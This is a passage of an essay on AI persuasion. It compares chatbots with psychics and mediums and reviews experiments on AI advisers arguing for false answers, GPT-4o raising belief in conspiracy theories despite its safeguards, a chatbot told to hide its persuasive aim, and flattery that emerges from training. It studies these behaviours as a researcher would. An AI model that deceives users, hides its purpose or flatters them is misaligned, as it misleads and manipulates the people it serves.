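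It was partly sensible for people to rely more on the AI than on the human advisers, so this doesn't show that they prefer machines as such. The human advisers were ordinary people who often knew little about the subject. Even when arguing for the right answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations. One explained that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The AI said something false in about 5% of such conversations.

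A good record helped the AI but hardly helped the human advisers. Human advisers who had always been right won the last disagreement 51% of the time, compared with 45% for those who had been right half the time. Perhaps people think machines are more consistent, or perhaps the human advisers gave poor explanations that offset their good record.

The human advisers also found it harder to argue for falsehoods. In the last conversation, they won 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The AI won 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers did worst, winning only 26% of the time, when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected themselves. Many people apparently find it awkward to argue for something they don't believe. A chatbot told to argue for a falsehood shows no such awkwardness, so listeners lose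 one of the clues that people rely on in Mercier's account of vigilance.

### How soon a mistake shows

Listeners can judge a speaker's reliability more easily when they can check the speaker's claims. Someone who follows a cook's advice to bake bread for five minutes will find out that evening that the advice was bad, and will think less of the cook. But a widow can't check a psychic's claim that her dead husband has forgiven her, and a pupil can't check a guru's claim that his soul is making progress. A demagogue who blames outsiders for the nation's decline can always say that things would have been worse without him. In such cases, listeners can judge only whether the speaker seems wise and whether the message feels right.

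People learn whom to trust partly by trusting someone and seeing what happens. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's book, describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trustful participants were also the best at judging whom to trust. Perhaps they had taken more chances and so had more practice, though good judges of character can also trust others at less risk. Either way, people learn little from trusting someone if they never see the results, which helps explain why someone who judges plumbers well can still be too quick to believe a prophet.

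Jones and colleagues note that for many questions people ask chatbots, feedback on the answer arrives late, has several possible causes, or never comes. The table applies this to common uses of chatbots.

| What people ask for | How an error shows | When |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet formula or a short program | It gives an error or an obviously wrong total, though some bugs stay hidden | Seconds to months |
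| A recipe, or help with a dripping tap | The dish is inedible or the tap still drips | The same day |
| Help with schoolwork | A teacher marks it | Days or weeks |
| A job application | No interview, which could have many causes | Weeks |
| Diet, investments or a change of career | Poor results, mixed up with luck and other choices | Months or years |
| A summary of a long report | Somebody reads the report | Often never |
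| Who was right in a quarrel | The other person objects, but may be wrong too | Often never |
| History or politics | Experts and opponents disagree | Seldom settled |
| God, the soul or the dead | Nothing that both sides would accept | Never |

Which row of the table a question belongs in depends on the question itself as well as its subject. "How many people were out of work last year?" is a political question with an answer anyone can look up. Medical advice could go almost anywhere in the table, because a rash may clear up in two days whatever the chatbot recommended, and a missed cancer may not show for years.

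Unlike most gurus, chatbots help with practical tasks, where users can see whether the advice works. A chatbot that helps someone fix a tap or a spreadsheet may earn trust it doesn't deserve on marriage or the soul, though a failed recipe would also give that person a reason to doubt it. Jones's experiments don't show how far trust earned on one subject carries over to another, because all the questions were of one general kind. But they do show that a good record can lead people to accept a bad answer. In the third experiment with feedback, the advisers that had been right four times went on to talk 67% of people out of a correct answer.

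### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

It should be hard to talk people out of conspiracy theories, since believers can treat a denial as part of the plot. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation.

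Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. Changes in policy opinions after a single conversation faded much faster. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims true. Many people took this as good news about human reason, and it fits Mercier's view well. Believers had often heard general denials before, but perhaps nobody had patiently answered their own reasons, and many of them changed their minds when the model did.

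But the model argued only against conspiracy theories, so the results couldn't show whether people were responding to the truth or to a long, specific and well-organised reply.

### Talking people into them

Costello, Rand, Pennycook and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026). In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to argue against the theory in some conversations and for it in others.

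A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised people's belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it lowered it. The standard version gave very similar results, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. People also liked the AI better when it argued for the conspiracy theory, and they trusted AI more afterward. A later conversation that corrected the false claims undid the new beliefs.

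The results are compatible with the earlier ones because the first experiments recruited believers, who had little room to believe more, while the later ones recruited people in the middle, who could move either way. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern with their reasoning questions, where unsure participants followed good and bad advice about equally.

### Evidence and the appearance of evidence

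In Jones's third experiment, a bare statement of the wrong answer persuaded 17% of people, while a conversation persuaded 42%. So these experiments don't show that people will believe anything an AI tells them. People wanted reasons, but had difficulty checking whether those reasons were true.

An argument can fail because its conclusion doesn't follow or because one of its premises is false. Listeners can often spot the first kind of failure by thinking. With the sourdough starter, everything they need is in the question. But suppose a chatbot says that a water company hid three failed safety tests in 2009, and that this suggests a cover-up. The conclusion follows well enough, but the listener would have to look outside the conversation to find out whether any tests failed. Mercier's logic puzzles test whether people can spot faulty reasoning, while most conspiracy theories depend on claims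 that people would have to check. That may be why people seem so rational in his examples and so easy to mislead in the later experiments by Costello and his colleagues. Participants in Hackenburg's experiments could also barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

In one experiment, Costello and his colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, and it became much less effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories. This was because a false theory has few true facts to support it, not because the listeners had become more vigilant. The same reasoning may also explain why Hackenburg's models were no more persuasive when told to invent information. A case for or against a rail scheme can draw on plenty of true claims, so an extra false one adds little.

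People therefore seem to follow what looks like evidence to them, and whether this leads them to the truth depends largely on where the evidence comes from. An honest speaker gives them mostly real evidence. But a speaker can mislead people while saying only true things, by choosing which ones to mention. For example, almost any large event leaves behind a few odd coincidences, and a chatbot could mislead people with an accurate list of them.

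## What weakens a persuasive speaker's hold

Listeners who can't check a speaker's evidence might still resist if somebody explains the speaker's methods, warns them about the speaker's aims or limits what the speaker can do. Conjurors explained the methods of Victorian spirit mediums to the mediums' followers, with mixed results.

### S. J. Davey's sham séances

Some Victorian mediums specialised in slate-writing, in which messages supposedly from spirits appeared on school slates that nobody seemed to have touched. S. J. Davey believed in it at first. In September 1884 he held two slates together in his library, found the word "Beware" on one and took the first train to London to show a friend. Some of his friends had written the word earlier as a hoax, and Davey had only glanced at the slates, though he felt sure he had examined both beforehand. After another friend saw the medium William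 Eglinton imitating the sound of writing, Davey took up conjuring to find out how much a trickster could do.

Davey then gave séances of his own, often under the name David Clifford. He urged his sitters to treat him as a conjuror and take precautions, but didn't confirm that it was all a trick. Afterwards he asked them to write down what they had seen. Richard Hodgson, an investigator for the Society for Psychical Research, posed as an ordinary sitter at some séances and watched Davey's hands. *The Possibilities of Mal-Observation* (Hodgson and Davey, 1887) contains the sitters' reports, with notes on their mistakes.

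The sitters included businessmen, engineers, lawyers, teachers and a professional conjuror. They described a letter in Japanese and answers to secret questions inside slates they had locked themselves. They also described a sitter screwing, cording and sealing slates together, then choosing a word that was later found written between them. None of them saw Davey write anything. He found that nearly all their emphatic statements about the conditions were wrong. One sitter, Mr Padshah, read a scrawled "Books" as "Boorzu" and took it as proof.

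When Davey admitted that he was a conjuror, sitters often replied that conjuring couldn't explain some particular test they remembered making. One wrote that they would keep believing in his powers until he showed them how he did it. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace went further and argued, according to the Society for Psychical Research's abstracts of its journal, that Davey must be a medium as well as a clever conjuror. Hodgson (1893), in *Reply to Mr. Alfred Russel Wallace*, complained that Wallace had missed the point by asking whether Davey's methods could account for what professional mediums did, when the séances were a test of witnesses. If someone remembers guarding a slate that they actually left alone for a minute, no true explanation will fit what they remember.

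Hodgson therefore doubted that publishing the methods would protect people. Mediums would invent new ones, and he had seen a conjuror explain a trick to someone and then perform it in front of them without their noticing.

### Houdini against the mediums

The escape artist Harry Houdini campaigned against mediums in the 1920s. He visited séances in disguise, sent assistants ahead to gather evidence and reproduced the mediums' effects on stage. He also sat on the committee that judged mediums for Scientific American's $2,500 prize, which nobody won. In 1926 he testified to Congress in favour of banning paid fortune-telling in Washington, D.C., but the bill failed.

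Houdini damaged several mediums' reputations, but nobody measured how many believers he converted. His former friend Arthur Conan Doyle decided that Houdini was himself a powerful medium, much as Wallace had thought Davey was one.

### Telling an audience that the psychic is a magician

Psychologists later tested whether an honest introduction would have helped. In *Occult belief*, Benassi, Singer and Reynolds (1980) had a magician perform in classrooms, introducing him to some students as a psychic and to others as a conjuror. They collected the students' written reactions and classified them by explanation. Psychic explanations were more common among students told he was a psychic. But according to *Magic Performances* (Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018), more than half the students told he was a conjuror still considered a psychic explanation.

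Later experiments also found that calling a performer a magician has little or no effect. Mohr, Koutrakis and Kuhn (2015), in *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation*, had 91 students in London watch a magician lay six pieces of paper face down, each with a name on it, and put a lit candle on each. One name was a dead person's, and after a volunteer blew the candles out, the candle on that name relit. Students who had read that the performer was a magician rated a psychic explanation at 2.11 out of 7, compared with 2.82 for those who had read that he was a psychic. Both groups thought trickery much more likely.

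Lesaffre and colleagues ran three more studies with 261 students. In two of them, the performer gave messages from a dead relative to a woman in the audience who was secretly his accomplice. He deliberately guessed two of five colours wrong to seem more genuine. (Davey had noticed that an occasional failed séance made his successes more impressive.) This time the label made no difference, and 96 students agreed with both the psychic and the conjuring explanations.

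However, these experiments were a poor test of a clear warning. In both, the lecturer first told all the students that the performer had passed most of the university's preliminary tests of psychic ability. Half of them then read that he was a magician, so they had to decide which of two official statements to believe.

In *Fake science*, Lan, Mohr and colleagues had 90 students in Beijing watch a performer who claimed to read tiny facial expressions to find out which hand held a coin. He actually used a hidden device. Students came away more convinced that people can read minds with such methods, and it made no difference whether the researchers called him a member of a magic association or a psychology association. The magic label didn't contradict his story, since a magician could also be good at reading faces, so it gave students little reason to reject it. Lan and colleagues add that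 in their earlier research a label had a significant effect only when they also explained how the trick worked.

### Finding out that you were fooled

*Believing in ESP* (Morris, 1980) describes a stronger remedy. Morris's colleague Steve Werk demonstrated "telepathy" to psychology students at Southern Illinois University. A student picked a card, and others telephoned Werk's friend, who named it correctly. Werk had told them to ask for "Mr Black", which was a code for the two of clubs. B, the second letter of the alphabet, meant two, and the final k meant clubs. After such demonstrations, usually about 80% of students said they believed in extrasensory perception (ESP) or believed in it more strongly than before.

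Morris then gave four classes the same 50-minute lecture against ESP. Two of the classes spent a few minutes hearing about the hoax before the lecture. Students rated their belief in ESP from 1 to 8.

| Class | Saw the "telepathy" | Heard that it was a hoax | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 3.64 |
| B | Yes | No | 1.66 |
| C | No | Yes, on another class | 3.21 |
| D | No | No | 2.80 |

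Learning about the hoax more than doubled the fall in belief among students who had seen the demonstration, but added only 0.41 points among those who hadn't. So the revelation probably worked mainly by removing the evidence that had impressed the first group. Belief fell further in class A partly because the demonstration had raised it beforehand, and the students Werk had fooled ended up no more sceptical than the others.

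Morris measured belief straight after the lecture and didn't follow up with the students later. But he found they quickly forgot how much they had believed. In one group, average belief fell from 5.83 to 3.23, and an hour after the first rating, students remembered that rating as 4.18. People who underestimate how badly a speaker fooled them may be less careful next time.

### Labelling messages as AI

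An equivalent remedy for AI is to tell people that a machine wrote what they are reading. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message on a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly split people into three groups. One was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another was told that a human policy expert did, and the third was told nothing about the author.

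The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their opinions, on how accurate they thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

Other experiments suggest that labels can change what people think of a message without making it less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI, but those judgments don't measure whether the arguments changed their minds. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects. Labels can even mislead people, as in an experiment reported by The Debrief in which saying that AI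 was involved made correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible.

The labels "magician" and "AI" seem to fail for different reasons. The students had seen something they couldn't explain, and being told the performer was a magician didn't explain it. Gallegos's participants mostly believed the AI label, but it gave them no reason to reject the argument, since a good case for paying student athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it.

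### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

A warning about the speaker's purpose gives people more reason for doubt. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. A third saw no notice, a third saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and the rest saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it what position to argue for, to use facts and evidence, and to hide its aim of persuading them.

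| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, including at least 98% of those who saw no notice, so they learned nothing new from the label, but they did from the instructions. People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and wanted stronger penalties for it.

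Even so, a chatbot moved people by six points after announcing that it planned to persuade them and hide that aim. The warning might have less effect once people have seen it many times, as happened with cookie notices. It might also have more effect on real voters, who could read it and leave, whereas participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. The experiment doesn't show which part of the warning worked. People may have reacted mostly to the instruction to hide the aim, which an honest campaign would not give.

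It's also unclear whether the warning left people better informed. Suppose a chatbot would change 100 people's minds, 70 towards the truth and 30 away from it. A warning that halves both numbers would stop 15 people from being misled, but it would also stop 35 from being corrected. A general warning is most useful against a speaker who is usually wrong. To do better, the warning would have to make people reject false claims more often than true ones, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't measure that.

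Checking with someone else can give people more specific help. Corrections undid the false beliefs in the conspiracy experiments, and feedback made Jones's students rely much less on a bad adviser. But someone has to supply the correction, and a second chatbot may make the same mistakes as the first.

### Teaching people how a chatbot works

Hyman taught his students cold reading so that they would see through it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a 15-minute game in which people play a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose between two acceptable replies to earn a reward. A score shows whether each choice would have improved the model.

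The researchers had 274 Americans either play the game or watch a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a GPT-4o chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or helped book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" ones. Players had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot. When it sought money for no particular cause, 32% of the people who had watched the video agreed to pay. Odds 42% lower would mean about 22%.

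The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1% to 66% lower odds. No money changed hands, and nobody tested the players again later. The game also included examples of manipulation and had players write persuasive messages, so it may have worked as a warning about persuasion, regardless of what they learned about training.

Players scored higher on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but their scores didn't predict whether the chatbot persuaded them. Trust in AI fell slightly in both groups, by about the same amount. Players rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and more persuasive than the other group did, so the game didn't simply make them view chatbots more negatively.

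Players also resisted the charity appeal, so the game seems to have made people harder to persuade in general. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more than non-players to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. This might mean players judged the two requests more carefully. But those averages leave out everyone who refused, and the game may have changed who agreed to pay.

### Changing how the chatbot speaks

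It may be easier to constrain a speaker than to train every listener. In one of the magician James Randi's hoaxes, two conjurors posed as psychics who could bend metal with their minds. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *James Randi*, they fooled researchers at Washington University in early experiments, but their apparent powers faded as the researchers tightened the conditions. The researchers didn't need to know how each trick worked. Scott's proposal for short debates with creationists followed the same logic.

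Developers have much more control over a chatbot's conditions, but most of their options have drawbacks. Shorter, slower replies made the AI less persuasive, but people also felt they had learned less from it. Someone who wants a lease explained would be worse off. A chatbot could slow down only when it gives an opinion on a contested question, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise one.

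When a chatbot says "I'm not sure" instead of answering, it also loses some answers that would have been right. Suppose it is asked 100 questions. It would be right 95% of the time on 60 of them and 50% of the time on the other 40, and it can tell which are which. If it answers everything, it gets 77 right and 23 wrong. If it declines the 40 doubtful ones, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong, so it avoids 20 mistakes but withholds 20 correct answers. That is clearly worthwhile for doses of medicine but probably not for pub quizzes. The chatbot could also give its best guess on the doubtful questions and say that it is only a guess, which would keep the 20 correct answers. But if it hedged on everything, users couldn't tell which answers to check.

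Training against flattery should reduce a chatbot's usefulness less, because agreement with a mistake is hardly useful. But it is difficult to do this without producing a chatbot that objects for the sake of it, which would be no better informed about a quarrel than a flatterer. Developers could test for both faults by having both people in a quarrel describe it to the chatbot separately. A flatterer would side with whichever person was typing, while a contrarian would side with the other. A good adviser would usually give both people compatible advice, unless they disagreed about the facts.

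A company might also lose customers to a more flattering rival. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update after the flattery became obvious, but milder flattery may never cause an outcry.

### From witchcraft to consumer law

British law long treated fortune-tellers as rogues. The Vagrancy Act of 1824 made it an offence to claim to tell fortunes in order to deceive people, and a court jailed the medium Helen Duncan under the Witchcraft Act of 1735 as late as 1944. Parliament replaced the Witchcraft Act with the Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951, which was more lenient towards sincere mediums because prosecutors had to show that a medium had acted for reward and had either intended to deceive or used a fraudulent device. The 1951 Act also exempted performances for entertainment.

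Hyman would have been hard to convict under the 1951 Act in his youth, because he believed in his palm readings. But a cynic would have told his clients the same things. In 2008 the government repealed the Act and left mediums to general consumer protection rules. Parliament rewrote those rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and the new version has applied since April 2025. The rules mainly concern whether a trader misled customers in a way likely to affect what they buy, so a sincere belief does not make a misleading claim lawful. They also take account of groups whom a trader could expect to be vulnerable, for reasons that include "credulity".

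Many British psychics responded by describing their readings as "for entertainment only". The experiments with magicians suggest that some clients will believe them anyway.

### Laws on manipulative chatbots

The European Union's AI Act combines a ban with a duty to inform. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A chatbot that flatters someone into buying a coat that doesn't suit them would almost certainly not violate either ban.

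Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has also required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. This may stop a chatbot from passing as a human friend or official, but on the evidence so far, it will do little to make an openly artificial chatbot less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to name its sponsor. They would have campaigns disclose both a chatbot's sponsor and its purpose, and let auditors check the disclosure, since a campaign could lie.

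Some American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or romance. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure and a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Users whom the operator knows to be children must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. The California law also lets people harmed by a violation sue.

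Crisis procedures seem more promising than reminders that a chatbot isn't human. Weizenbaum's secretary already knew that ELIZA was a program, and most people who grow attached to a companion chatbot presumably know that it is one too.

### Why intent and harm are hard to prove

A fraudulent medium can always claim to be sincere, and a prosecutor can't directly observe what the medium believes. Chatbots sometimes leave better evidence. If a campaign writes instructions telling a chatbot to hide its purpose, an investigator can demand to see them. But preference training can make a chatbot flatter people without anyone intending it or writing an instruction to do so.

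Lawmakers can partly avoid this problem by looking at effects. The EU's ban covers techniques that have either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, and under the Act's preamble a company need not have intended significant harm. But lawyers can still argue about whether "purposefully" covers flattery that emerged from training. A company that measured the flattery, saw its effect on users and released the chatbot anyway would have a weaker defence than one that never knew. This gives companies a reason not to measure it, unless the law requires them to.

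The effect of persuasion is easier to prove for a group than for one person. Suppose that in an experiment 30 people in 100 buy a useless investment after talking to a manipulative chatbot, and 20 in 100 buy it after talking to a fair one. If the manipulation deterred nobody from buying, it caused 10 of the 30 purchases. A regulator could act on that figure. But the chance that the manipulation caused any particular buyer's purchase is only one in three, and a civil court usually requires a claim to be more likely true than not. A client who says a psychic persuaded her to leave her husband faces the same problem, because she may have been about to leave him anyway.
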